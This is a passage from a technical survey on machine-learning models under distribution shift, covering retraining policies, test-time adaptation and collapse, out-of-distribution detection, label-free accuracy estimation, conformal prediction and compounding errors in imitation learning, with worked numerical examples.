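The error-threshold policy used up 66–77% of its retrainings before the drift had begun. It retrained when the average error over 200 predictions exceeded 27%, and the normal error rate was 23.8%. That average has a standard error of 3 points, so chance alone would often push it over the threshold. ADWIN retrained too little under gradual drift. There was no sharp contrast between older and newer errors, and it used only 30% of its retrainings.

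A fixed schedule retrains the model needlessly when nothing has changed, and leaves an outdated model in use until the next scheduled date. Retraining can also take longer than the interval between dates. In one of Dasari's settings, a new model needed 520 steps and the schedule called for one every 500, so the system skipped every second retraining. Under recurring drift, conditions switched every 1,000 steps, and a fixed schedule matched that timing only by luck. The alarm-based policies did slightly better there, but the difference could have been due to chance.

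When the linear model also made a small update after every labelled example, the choice of retraining policy no longer mattered. Accuracy on the artificial data was about 77% even without retraining. But Dasari's simulations assumed that every label arrived immediately, and large networks may respond differently to small updates.

None of these policies weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of errors. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, do this directly. If a retraining costs c, an error costs e and the model makes N predictions per period, the total cost is

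c × (number of retrainings) + eN × (sum of the error rates over all periods)

For example, if retraining costs $10,000 (c), an error costs $5 (e) and the model makes 100,000 predictions a month (N), then c/(eN) is 0.02. Retraining pays off if the reductions in the monthly error rate add up to more than two percentage points while the new model is in use. The developer has to predict those reductions, often from only 10 to 20 earlier data sets. Regol and colleagues' method forecasts the accuracy of the current model and of possible future ones, and estimates the uncertainty of each forecast. It had lower total costs than the alternatives on seven data sets. They also found that drift detectors trigger retraining far too often when retraining is expensive.

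The developer also has to choose which data to retrain on. A road model retrained each September on the last three months of data has no examples of ice, so every winter it is unprepared for a shift that has happened before. Keeping all past data avoids this but can mix contradictory examples. If half the dark roads in the data come from mild weather, when 40% are slippery, and half from frost, when 80% are, the model learns a probability of 60%, which is wrong for both kinds of weather. Adding temperature as an input would let it learn a separate probability for each. The developer could also store the winter model and reuse it the next winter, but this requires recognising when winter conditions have returned.

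### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation updates a model during use from unlabelled inputs. Its best-known method is Tent, from 2021, which Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, describe. Tent lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty:

H(x) = −Σ P(c|x) log P(c|x)

where the sum runs over the possible classes c. If the model gives two classes probabilities of 70% and 30%, the entropy is 0.61, and at 90% and 10% it is 0.33. For each batch of inputs, Tent recomputes the averages and variances that batch normalisation uses to rescale the signals inside the network. It then takes one training step that lowers the average entropy, changing only a scale and a shift for each rescaled signal.

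The training step makes the model more confident in whichever class it already prefers. This can help if most of its predictions are right, but it also reinforces the wrong ones, and the updated model then makes the predictions for the next step. The formula doesn't measure whether predictions are correct, so a model can reach an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, by assigning every input to the same class with complete certainty, which researchers call collapse.

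Niu and colleagues found that Tent becomes unstable when a batch mixes several kinds of shift, when it contains few inputs, or when some classes are much more common than others at a given time. In each case, the batch's averages and variances poorly represent the inputs that follow. A car's camera could easily produce such batches, since consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. Replacing batch normalisation with a method that normalises each input separately made adaptation more stable, but models could still collapse under severe shifts. Just before a collapse, a few noisy inputs often caused very large updates.

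### Conflicting evidence on collapse

Two studies from 2026 tested Tent on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs in ten classes with the same 15 kinds of distortion as ImageNet-C, and came to opposite conclusions. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) found that Tent raised accuracy by an average of 13.29 percentage points across 75 combinations of distortion and severity. Recomputing the averages and variances alone, without any training step, raised it by 12.17 points. Tent reduced accuracy in six of the 75 combinations, all of them mild distortions that the original model handled well. Tent also showed no sign of collapse when run on 256 consecutive batches without being reset. When Gaussian noise came back after 160 batches of other distortions, accuracy on it was two points higher than the first time.

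Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, ran the 15 distortions at their highest severity 20 times. The unadapted model averaged 56.5% accuracy and Tent averaged 20.1%, not far above the 10% expected from random guessing.

The length of the test probably explains most of the disagreement. With 10,000 images per distortion and batches of 64, the repeated sequence involves about 47,000 updates, over 180 times as many as the 256-batch test. Guha Majumdar and Saha say they did not test longer streams. At the highest severity, their unadapted model also scored 56.5%, and Tent raised this by about 25 points, to 81.4%, when they kept each run short by restarting it for each distortion. Over a long run, the same method can lose 36 points.

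Many newer methods try to prevent collapse with a second copy of the model, the teacher, whose predictions guide the updates. The teacher's parameters are usually a running average of the model's parameters that keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step. Sójka and colleagues show that this only delays collapse. After 1,000 updates the original parameters make up 37% of the average, and after 10,000 less than 0.01%, so the teacher gradually absorbs the mistakes of the model it is supposed to correct. Four methods of this kind fell below the unadapted model's accuracy in 21 of 40 long tests, but in only three when the teacher was frozen at its original parameters. However, freezing the teacher also limits useful adaptation. On the long version of ImageNet-C, it reduced the accuracy of one method, CoTTA, from 52.8% to 35.4%, which was still above the unadapted model's 18.0%.

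A cruder remedy is to restore the original model at fixed intervals, which kept accuracy at 81.1% in the long CIFAR-10-C test. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) argue that fixed resets also erase useful learning and can come too early or too late. Their method resets only when the predictions in a batch concentrate on fewer classes than usual, and it starts with the layers nearest the output, where they expect the damage to begin. It improved on the best earlier result by 44% on a difficult long benchmark. However, predictions can also concentrate because the scene has changed, as when a car turns onto a motorway and almost everything in view is a vehicle.

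Adaptation also takes time, which most tests ignore. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) measured this on ImageNet-C. An ordinary prediction for a batch of 64 images took 39 milliseconds, while Tent needed 97 before it was ready for the next batch. Without time limits, Tent reached 42.9% accuracy and the unadapted model 18.2%. When a new batch arrived every 40 milliseconds, Tent could process only 41% of them. With the missed batches counted as errors, its accuracy was 16.6%, lower than with no adaptation. Recomputing only the averages and variances added about two milliseconds and gave 30.8%. Tent could keep up if batches arrived at least 100 milliseconds apart, so the result depends on how much spare computing power the system has.

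### Monitoring a model that adapts

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alarm for when adaptation no longer keeps the error rate acceptable. If the deployment data had labels, the alarm would simply go off when the average error since deployment, minus an allowance for chance, exceeded the original error rate by more than a set tolerance.

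Without labels, they flag each prediction whose uncertainty is above a threshold. Some flagged predictions are right and some unflagged ones are wrong, so

error rate = share flagged − share flagged but right + share wrong but not flagged

In deployment, the developer can observe only the share of predictions that are flagged. Suppose the share flagged but correct is no higher than on labelled examples from the training distribution, or that unflagged errors offset any increase. Then the error rate is at least the share flagged in deployment minus the share flagged but correct on the labelled examples. For example, if 30% of predictions are flagged in deployment and 8% of the labelled examples are flagged but correct, the error rate is at least 22%, before allowing for chance.

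Tent makes a model more confident whether or not it is right, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer predictions. Schirmer and colleagues therefore recompute the threshold after each update by running the current model on 1,000 labelled examples from the training distribution. In their tests, the alarm went off within 25 steps under severe noise and did not go off when nothing had shifted. It also worked when they deliberately made Tent collapse by using a very high learning rate.

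The guarantee depends on the assumption about flagged predictions, which the developer can check only with labels from deployment. The assumption held in most of the experiments, but for methods that adapt only a network's last layer, uncertainty was such a poor guide that the alarm failed under severe shifts until the researchers replaced uncertainty with another measure. The alarm can also be slow, because it uses an average over the whole period since deployment. If a model is wrong on 20% of inputs for 10,000 batches and then on 90%, that average takes about 770 more batches to rise by five percentage points. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that this delay may be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one.

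## Can a deployed model tell that its inputs have changed?

Schirmer and colleagues' alarm needs no labels from deployment, unlike DDM and ADWIN, which track errors on labelled data. Methods that work without labels do one of three tasks. Some flag a single unfamiliar input, such as the first snow-covered road a camera records. Some detect a change across a batch of inputs, even if each one looks familiar. Others estimate how far accuracy has fallen, which is usually what the developer most wants to know. A method that does well at one task can fail at another.

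### What the inputs cannot show

When ice made more of the dark roads slippery, the distribution of the images stayed the same. The distribution of anything a monitor could compute from the images, including the model's confidence, also stayed the same, so collecting more images would not help detect the change.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs determine a model's accuracy only if the developer's assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible P(y|x). Knowing that the shift is either covariate shift or label shift is not enough, because the same rise in dark roads can fit both and implies a different error rate under each. Every method below relies on such an assumption, stated or not.

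### Flagging a single unfamiliar input

The last layer of a classifier computes a score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed flagging an input when the classifier's highest class probability is below a threshold. Softmax computes these probabilities from exponentials of the class scores, so a small lead in score can produce a high probability. With two classes, a lead of 2.3 gives 91%. When they fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The noise was still fairly easy to detect because confidence on real digits was usually higher.

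The standard measure of such a detector is the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. The softmax test reached 90% when telling noise from digits and 95% when telling photographs of scenes from the ten kinds of object a network knew. It did worse when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the familiar ones, reaching 75% for newsgroup topics left out of training and 61% for weblogs given to a grammar tagger trained on newspaper text. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still called the softmax test hard to beat. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, compared four ways to train a classifier and found that the ordinary loss function gave the most consistent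 detection overall.

Other detectors use the features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. If e(x) is this list for an input x, μ_c its average over the training examples of class c, and Σ its covariance, the Mahalanobis distance is

min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the nearest class, relative to how much the training features vary in that direction. Density methods fit a model of p(x) and flag inputs to which the model assigns low density. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) applies a similar idea to the softmax probabilities. The method splits the data at random and treats a point as an outlier if only a few splits are needed to isolate it.

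### The case against these detectors

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that no adjustment to softmax confidence or feature distance can make these scores reliable. Softmax confidence measures how hard it is to choose between the known classes, and feature distance measures whether the network's internal numbers are unusual. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution. A network trained to separate cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes either from an airplane. If an airplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs, the network may label it a cat or a dog with high confidence.

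In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. For larger networks trained on ImageNet, they identified the directions in feature space that best separated a set of unfamiliar images from ImageNet. Using only those directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others. A developer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like therefore can't choose the right directions.

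Confidence was sometimes low on familiar images and high on unfamiliar ones. Predictions were uncertain for familiar ImageNet photographs that show several objects, and using confidence to distinguish these from unfamiliar images gave an AUROC of only about 60%. Confidence was no better than chance at detecting photographs of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class. Across 14 networks, confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

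Li and colleagues then tested the usual remedies. Combining confidence with feature distance helped on some data sets but not on others. Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about an extra set of unfamiliar images, improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on known classes by over 10% under covariate shift. Adding a class for "anything else" worked only for inputs similar to the examples of that class. For instance, a network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", put bottles and cans in the extra class but not hamsters and mice.

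Ensembles of models measure epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from having limited training data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* treats measuring it accurately as a requirement for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow, while unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. In their test with three classes, more training data made detection worse. Detection improved with larger pretrained networks, but only slowly as their size increased. On the hardest set of images, even the largest network left more than 5% error that no method based on its features could remove.

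Density models have a different problem. Even a perfect model of the familiar inputs may not be the best way to detect unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar ones follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A perfect model of the familiar inputs flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Flagging the largest values gives 92.1%, because values far below 0 are rare but almost always familiar. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives the ideal score as p_ood(x)/p_id(x), the ratio of an input's probability among unfamiliar inputs to its probability among familiar ones. This ratio has the same form as an importance weight, and estimating it requires a sample of the unfamiliar inputs.

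Some poor results in this field come from faulty benchmarks instead. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes one whose "unfamiliar" images included a class the network had trained on. Fixing this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. This doesn't affect Li and colleagues' argument, since a network that never learned about dogs has the same problem on a clean benchmark. But the argument matters less if the developer wants to catch mistakes rather than unfamiliar inputs. In that case, the developer doesn't need an alarm for an image taken at night if the model classifies it correctly. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's test on small photographs, confidence separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 93%.

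### Why most alarms are false

Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is a poor guide when one kind of input is much rarer than the other. Suppose 1 camera frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar frames but also 5% of familiar ones. In 10,000 frames, it raises on average 0.95 correct alarms and about 500 false ones (9,999 × 0.05), so only about 1 alarm in 530 is correct. At 30 frames a second, false alarms would average 1.5 a second, too many for a car to slow down or call for help each time.

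For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to catch 95% of unfamiliar images with a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,500. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the confidence-based detectors that Li and colleagues tested caught fewer than 40% of unfamiliar images on average, so fewer than 1 alarm in 1,250 would be real. Requiring three flagged frames in a row would reduce the false-alarm rate to 1 in 8,000 if false alarms on different frames were independent. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever triggers one false alarm will often trigger the next two as well.

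### Noticing that a batch has changed

A batch of inputs can reveal a shift that no single input reveals. Dark and light roads both occur in the training data, so neither is unfamiliar. But if 19 of 100 new roads are dark, compared with 10% in the training data, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce 19 or more only about 0.5% of the time. If 4 of 20 new roads are dark, the share is similar, but chance would produce 4 or more about 13% of the time, so the developer can't conclude much. This is a simple case of a two-sample test, which computes how probable a difference at least this large would be if both samples came from the same distribution.

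An image has thousands of pixels, and statistical tests lose much of their power when applied to that many numbers at once. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) therefore reduced each image to a few numbers first. They compared the distribution of each number in the two samples with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Running K tests gives K chances of a false alarm, so they set the significance level of each test at 5%/K. Of the reductions they tried, the classifier's softmax probabilities worked best. The table shows how often this method detected shifts they created in images of digits and everyday objects.

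| Size of the shift | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

When a shift affected only 10% of the images, the method detected it 25% of the time with 100 images and 54% of the time with 1,000. Rare changes can therefore go unnoticed for a long time. The tests also assume that the images are independent. Rabanser and colleagues leave streams of related images, such as video, as an open problem.

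A correctly detected shift may not affect a model's accuracy. In one test, a classifier was trained on photographs of objects from one side and then given photographs of the other side. The detection method found the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The same method also found a shift between the official training and test images of MNIST, the standard handwritten-digit dataset. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, which makes no practical difference to a classifier. A two-sample test checks for any difference, and with enough data it will find very small ones.

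Rabanser and colleagues test whether a shift is harmful by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. A person then labels the inputs that this classifier most confidently identifies as new. If the deployed model gets many of these wrong, the shift is harmful. This required labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the sample.

Newer methods are designed to work without labels. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes monitoring disagreement between models instead of changes in the inputs, and proves that this detects harmful shifts under certain assumptions. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests a detector for pretrained models for tabular data. The detector's alarm grew stronger as harmful shifts became more severe. Small harmless shifts did not set it off, but larger harmless ones did. The paper describes this as about the best a monitor can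 realistically do without labels.

The same change in a model's input data can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the inputs. Leest and colleagues distinguish these two causes. Their method estimates the model's accuracy by reproducing both kinds of change on old data with known labels and measuring accuracy there. In tests with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates.

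### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg and colleagues also proposed a simple estimate based on confidence. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of held-back training examples. The developer finds the confidence level that 10% of the model's predictions on those examples fall below, say 70%. If 25% of predictions in deployment fall below 70% confidence, the estimated error rate is 25%. The predictions below the threshold don't have to be the wrong ones, as long as their share of all predictions rises and falls with the error rate. In the team's tests on images and text, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

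A second kind of estimate uses the pattern mentioned earlier, in which agreement between networks follows the same line as accuracy. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measure how often pairs of networks agree on old and new inputs, fit a line to the rescaled results, and use it to convert a network's old accuracy into a new one. For small photographs with added fog, the line was

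Φ⁻¹(new) = 0.870 Φ⁻¹(old) − 0.239

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For a network with 95% accuracy on clear images, this predicts 88.3% in fog. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%. Where the pattern held, the estimates were off by at most two percentage points on average. It did not hold for tissue slides from a new hospital, but agreement also failed to follow a line there, so the developer would have had a warning without any labels.

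In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods for predicting models' performance, using 1,444 models and 29 data sets. For each data set, they computed the rank correlation between the models' predicted and actual performance. This is 1 if a method ranks the models correctly and about 0 if its ranking is no better than chance. They called a method effective if its correlation was above 0.7.

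| Data after the shift | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted small photographs | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Re-collected ImageNet images | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Satellite images, new times and regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Wildlife at new camera locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
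| Faces of blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods do best on artificial distortions, which most earlier studies used to test them. The last three rows contain strong spurious features, which seem to explain the poor results there. For example, networks that learn to associate blond hair with women confidently label blond men as not blond, so their confidence is high when they are wrong. The estimates worked well when Yu and colleagues split another data set into groups without a strong spurious feature, which supports this explanation. The last three rows are deliberately hard, since each contains only the group on which models usually do worst, but a developer would particularly want a warning about such a group. A negative correlation means that the method tends to rank the worse models higher. Even a high correlation shows only that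 a method can rank models, not that it gives the right error rate for any of them.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces each single prediction with a set of possible answers, wide enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose a model predicts a car's braking distance, and the developer has 99 labelled cases that the model was not trained on. The developer sorts the model's 99 errors by size and takes the 90th smallest, say 4 metres. The prediction for a new case is then the model's output plus or minus 4 metres. If the old and new cases come from the same distribution, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest and therefore inside the interval. This "coverage" holds for any model, though a bad model needs wider intervals.

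The guarantee is an average over all inputs. If a tenth of roads are dark, the intervals could contain the right answer on 98% of light roads and only 18% of dark ones, and coverage would still be 90%. If half the roads become dark, coverage falls to 58%.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) corrects for this by giving each past error its importance weight before choosing the cut-off. With weights of 5 for dark roads and 0.56 for light ones, the interval widens until it covers 90% of the new mixture. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) does the same for label shift. Both corrections rely on the same assumptions as any reweighting. They also reduce the effective sample size, which makes actual coverage vary more from one calibration sample to the next, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out. In *Coverage Guarantees for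 Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026), Siahkali, Verma and Gupta use the model's guesses as labels for the new inputs. This recovered some of the lost coverage but made the prediction sets larger.

### Adjusting the intervals after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop all assumptions about the shift, but need the correct answer after each prediction. Let α be the intended share of misses, such as 0.1, and let err(t) be 1 if the interval at step t misses the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The method uses an adjustable level α(t), which starts at α and changes after every step:

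α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

The interval at step t covers a fraction 1 − α(t) of past errors. With γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits offset one miss. The table shows what happens if a sudden shift causes three misses in a row.

| Step | α(t) | Share of past errors covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 94.5% | miss |
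| 3 | 0.010 | 99% | miss |
| 4 | −0.035 | unlimited interval | hit |
| 5 | −0.030 | unlimited interval | hit |
| 6–10 | −0.025 to −0.005 | unlimited interval | hits |
| 11 | 0.000 | 100% | hit or miss |

From step 4 to step 10, the interval contains every possible braking distance, so it is certain to be right but gives the car no information. The method uses these seven predictions to make up for three misses, when the intervals were too narrow.

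This is also why the guarantee needs no assumptions. The level α(t) can never go below −γ or above 1 + γ, because an unlimited interval can't miss and an empty one can't hit. Adding up the updates over T steps then shows that the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

For γ = 0.05, the bound is 19/T, so it takes 1,900 predictions to guarantee a share within one percentage point of the target. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, it takes 18,100. A larger γ makes the intervals adapt faster but also fluctuate more.

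The guarantee covers the average miss rate, not any particular step or type of input. If a tenth of roads are icy, a method that misses on every icy road and never misses elsewhere still meets a 10% target exactly. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore calls this weaker than the usual guarantee.

In practice, the method often does better than its guarantee. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days. Coverage stayed close to 90%, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when fixed intervals failed. But an average over 500 trading days, about two years, can hide a month of poor coverage. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) measured coverage over windows of 250 steps in a test with a sudden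 artificial shift. The standard adaptive method's coverage recovered poorly after the shift, although its average over the whole run was above the 90% target.

### Evidence from the pandemic

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested these methods on a naturally occurring shift in supply-chain business records. There were eight prediction tasks, such as predicting the payment terms of an order. Lee trained models on records from before February 2020, calibrated the prediction sets on records from February to July 2020, and tested them on later records. The target was 90% coverage. The table shows results for five of the tasks, averaged over 50 runs.

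| Task | Possible answers | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Importance of the top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 54.2% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 50.7% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 47.3% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 23.9% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 42.6% |

Across the eight tasks, coverage fell by 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. Three standard shift tests detected a shift in every task, but the strength of the signal was almost unrelated to the size of the drop (a rank correlation of at most 0.19). The tests would have raised the same alarm for the payment-terms model, which had become almost useless, and the sales-office model, which was still working fine.

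The adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès raised coverage by 48 to 72 points on the three worst tasks, but it needed very large prediction sets to do so. For the sales group, a typical set contained 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers. Lee considered only the shipping-condition model still usable, whose sets contained about 30% of the 45 possible answers.

Lee proposes checking before deployment how much a model depends on its most important feature. The models for shipping condition and sales group relied mainly on document numbers, and only about 2% of those numbers occurred in both the training and the test data. Across 16 tasks from this and other fields, dependence on one feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the loss of coverage. The result applies mainly to gradient-boosted trees, the type of model in the table, and the correlation was much weaker for random forests and neural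 networks. Lee derived the 40% warning threshold from the eight supply-chain tasks themselves, and it would have flagged the sales-office model even though that model lost almost no coverage.

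## Why do errors grow when a model's actions decide what it sees next?

The supply-chain models in Lee's study only made predictions, and the pandemic changed their inputs. A model that steers a car works in a closed loop, where its actions affect what it sees next, so its own mistakes can shift its inputs too.

### How a cloned policy leaves the road

The simplest way to learn a policy from an expert is behaviour cloning. Developers record what the expert observed and did, then train a model in the ordinary way to predict the action from the observation. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a model that learned this way to steer a car in a video game, but quickly drove off the road. Its error on held-back data was close to its training error, so it had not overfitted. The model was also not too simple for the task, and recording more laps did not help.

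The held-back data came from the expert's laps. An expert stays near the middle of the road, so very few images were taken from the edge. Sooner or later the program steers slightly wrong and the car drifts. The next image is unlike most of the training images, which makes another mistake more likely, and the car drifts further.

This is covariate shift, because the expert's choice in each situation stays the same. Importance weights help little here, since the expert's laps contain almost no images from the edge. The deployment distribution also changes every time the developer changes the policy.

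### The quadratic bound

Suppose a task takes T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the policy's action differs from the expert's with probability ε, averaged over the steps of the expert's own runs. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, they would add at most εT to the total loss. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the added loss can instead grow with the square of T.

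To derive the bound, let εₜ be the probability of a mistake at step t of an expert's run, so that the εₜ add up to εT. Until its first mistake, the policy is in the same situations as the expert would be. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ. From then on there is no guarantee about what the policy does, and it may pay the full cost of 1 on each of the T − t + 1 steps that remain. Hence

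extra cost ≤ Σ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ εₜ = εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 1,000. This guarantees nothing, because no policy can have a total loss above 1,000 over 1,000 steps. No tighter bound of this kind is possible. A policy that is always wrong on the first step and right on the other 999 has an error rate of 0.001, but if the first mistake is irreversible, its total loss is 1,000.

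Total error is lower when mistakes are equally likely at every step, but it still grows much faster than the number of steps. The table assumes ε = 0.001.

| Steps T | εT | Expected cost if no mistake can be undone | εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Most driving mistakes are reversible. Bagnell suggests reading T as the number of steps over which a mistake still has effects, which may be far smaller than the length of the journey.

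### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Developers first train a policy on the expert's runs. Then they let this policy drive while the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. They add these examples to the earlier ones, train a new policy on all of them and repeat. If the policy drifts to the edge of the road, the next round of training data includes how the expert would steer back.

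The resulting bound is uεT plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner reaches, and u is the most a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the learner drives for t steps and then hands over to the expert. Handing over one step later can add to the cost only if the two would act differently at that step, and then it adds at most u. Since they differ at an average rate of ε, the expected added cost over all T steps is at most uεT.

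With ε = 0.001, T = 1,000 and u = 1, the bound is 1 instead of 1,000. If the expert loses five steps recovering from a mistake, u is about 5 and so is the bound. If recovery is impossible, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound εT² again. DAgger therefore prevents mistakes from compounding only when the expert can recover from them.

The guarantee applies to the best of the policies trained along the way, and the number of rounds it requires grows roughly in proportion to uT. It also requires that the chosen type of model can imitate the expert well on the whole collection of situations. Otherwise, ε will be large.

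Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. The cloned policy fell off about three or four times a lap, however many of the expert's laps it learned from. With one lap of new data per round, DAgger's policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data contained no examples of getting free.

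A half-trained policy can safely fall off the track in a game, but on a real road it would have to get into dangerous positions before an expert could say how to get out of them.

### Is plain cloning really worse?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic growth is partly an artefact of how earlier work measured errors. Suppose the developer chooses among N possible policies, one of which is the expert's, and has n recorded runs. The standard analysis bounds the error rate per step by about log(N)/n, so the total error in use is at most about T² log(N)/n. Foster and colleagues study cloning with the loss −log P(y|x), where y is the expert's action, and show that the probability of the policy departing from the expert anywhere in a run is also at most about log(N)/n. A departure adds at most T to the total error, so the total is at most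 about T log(N)/n.

For a million possible policies, 10,000 runs and T = 1,000, the two bounds are about 1,400 and 1.4, ignoring constant factors. This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell. The policy that is always wrong on the first step still has a total loss of 1,000, but its mistake would show up in every recorded run, so training would reject it.

The result holds only if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and a single policy covers all the steps. If the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, asking the expert during training can't improve on their bound. They accept that asking the expert often helps in practice and conclude that the theory is too coarse to explain why.

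### Small errors in continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' result relies on matching the expert's actions exactly, which is feasible for button presses but not for steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a policy can come within 1/n of the right value on average and still never match it. It then matters whether small deviations fade or grow, which depends on stability.

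Let xₜ be the state of a system at step t, such as a car's position and speed, and aₜ the action. Compare two runs, one with states xₜ and actions aₜ and the other with xₜ′ and aₜ′. The system is exponentially stable in their sense if

|xₜ₊₁ − xₜ₊₁′| ≤ C ρᵗ |x₁ − x₁′| + C Σₖ ρᵗ⁻ᵏ |aₖ − aₖ′|

for some constant C and some ρ below 1, with k running from 1 to t. The influence of any disturbance then fades by a constant factor per step. With ρ = 0.9, it falls to 35% after ten steps. A pendulum that hangs down is stable without any control ("open-loop stable"). A broom balanced on someone's palm is stable only while the person keeps correcting it ("closed-loop stable").

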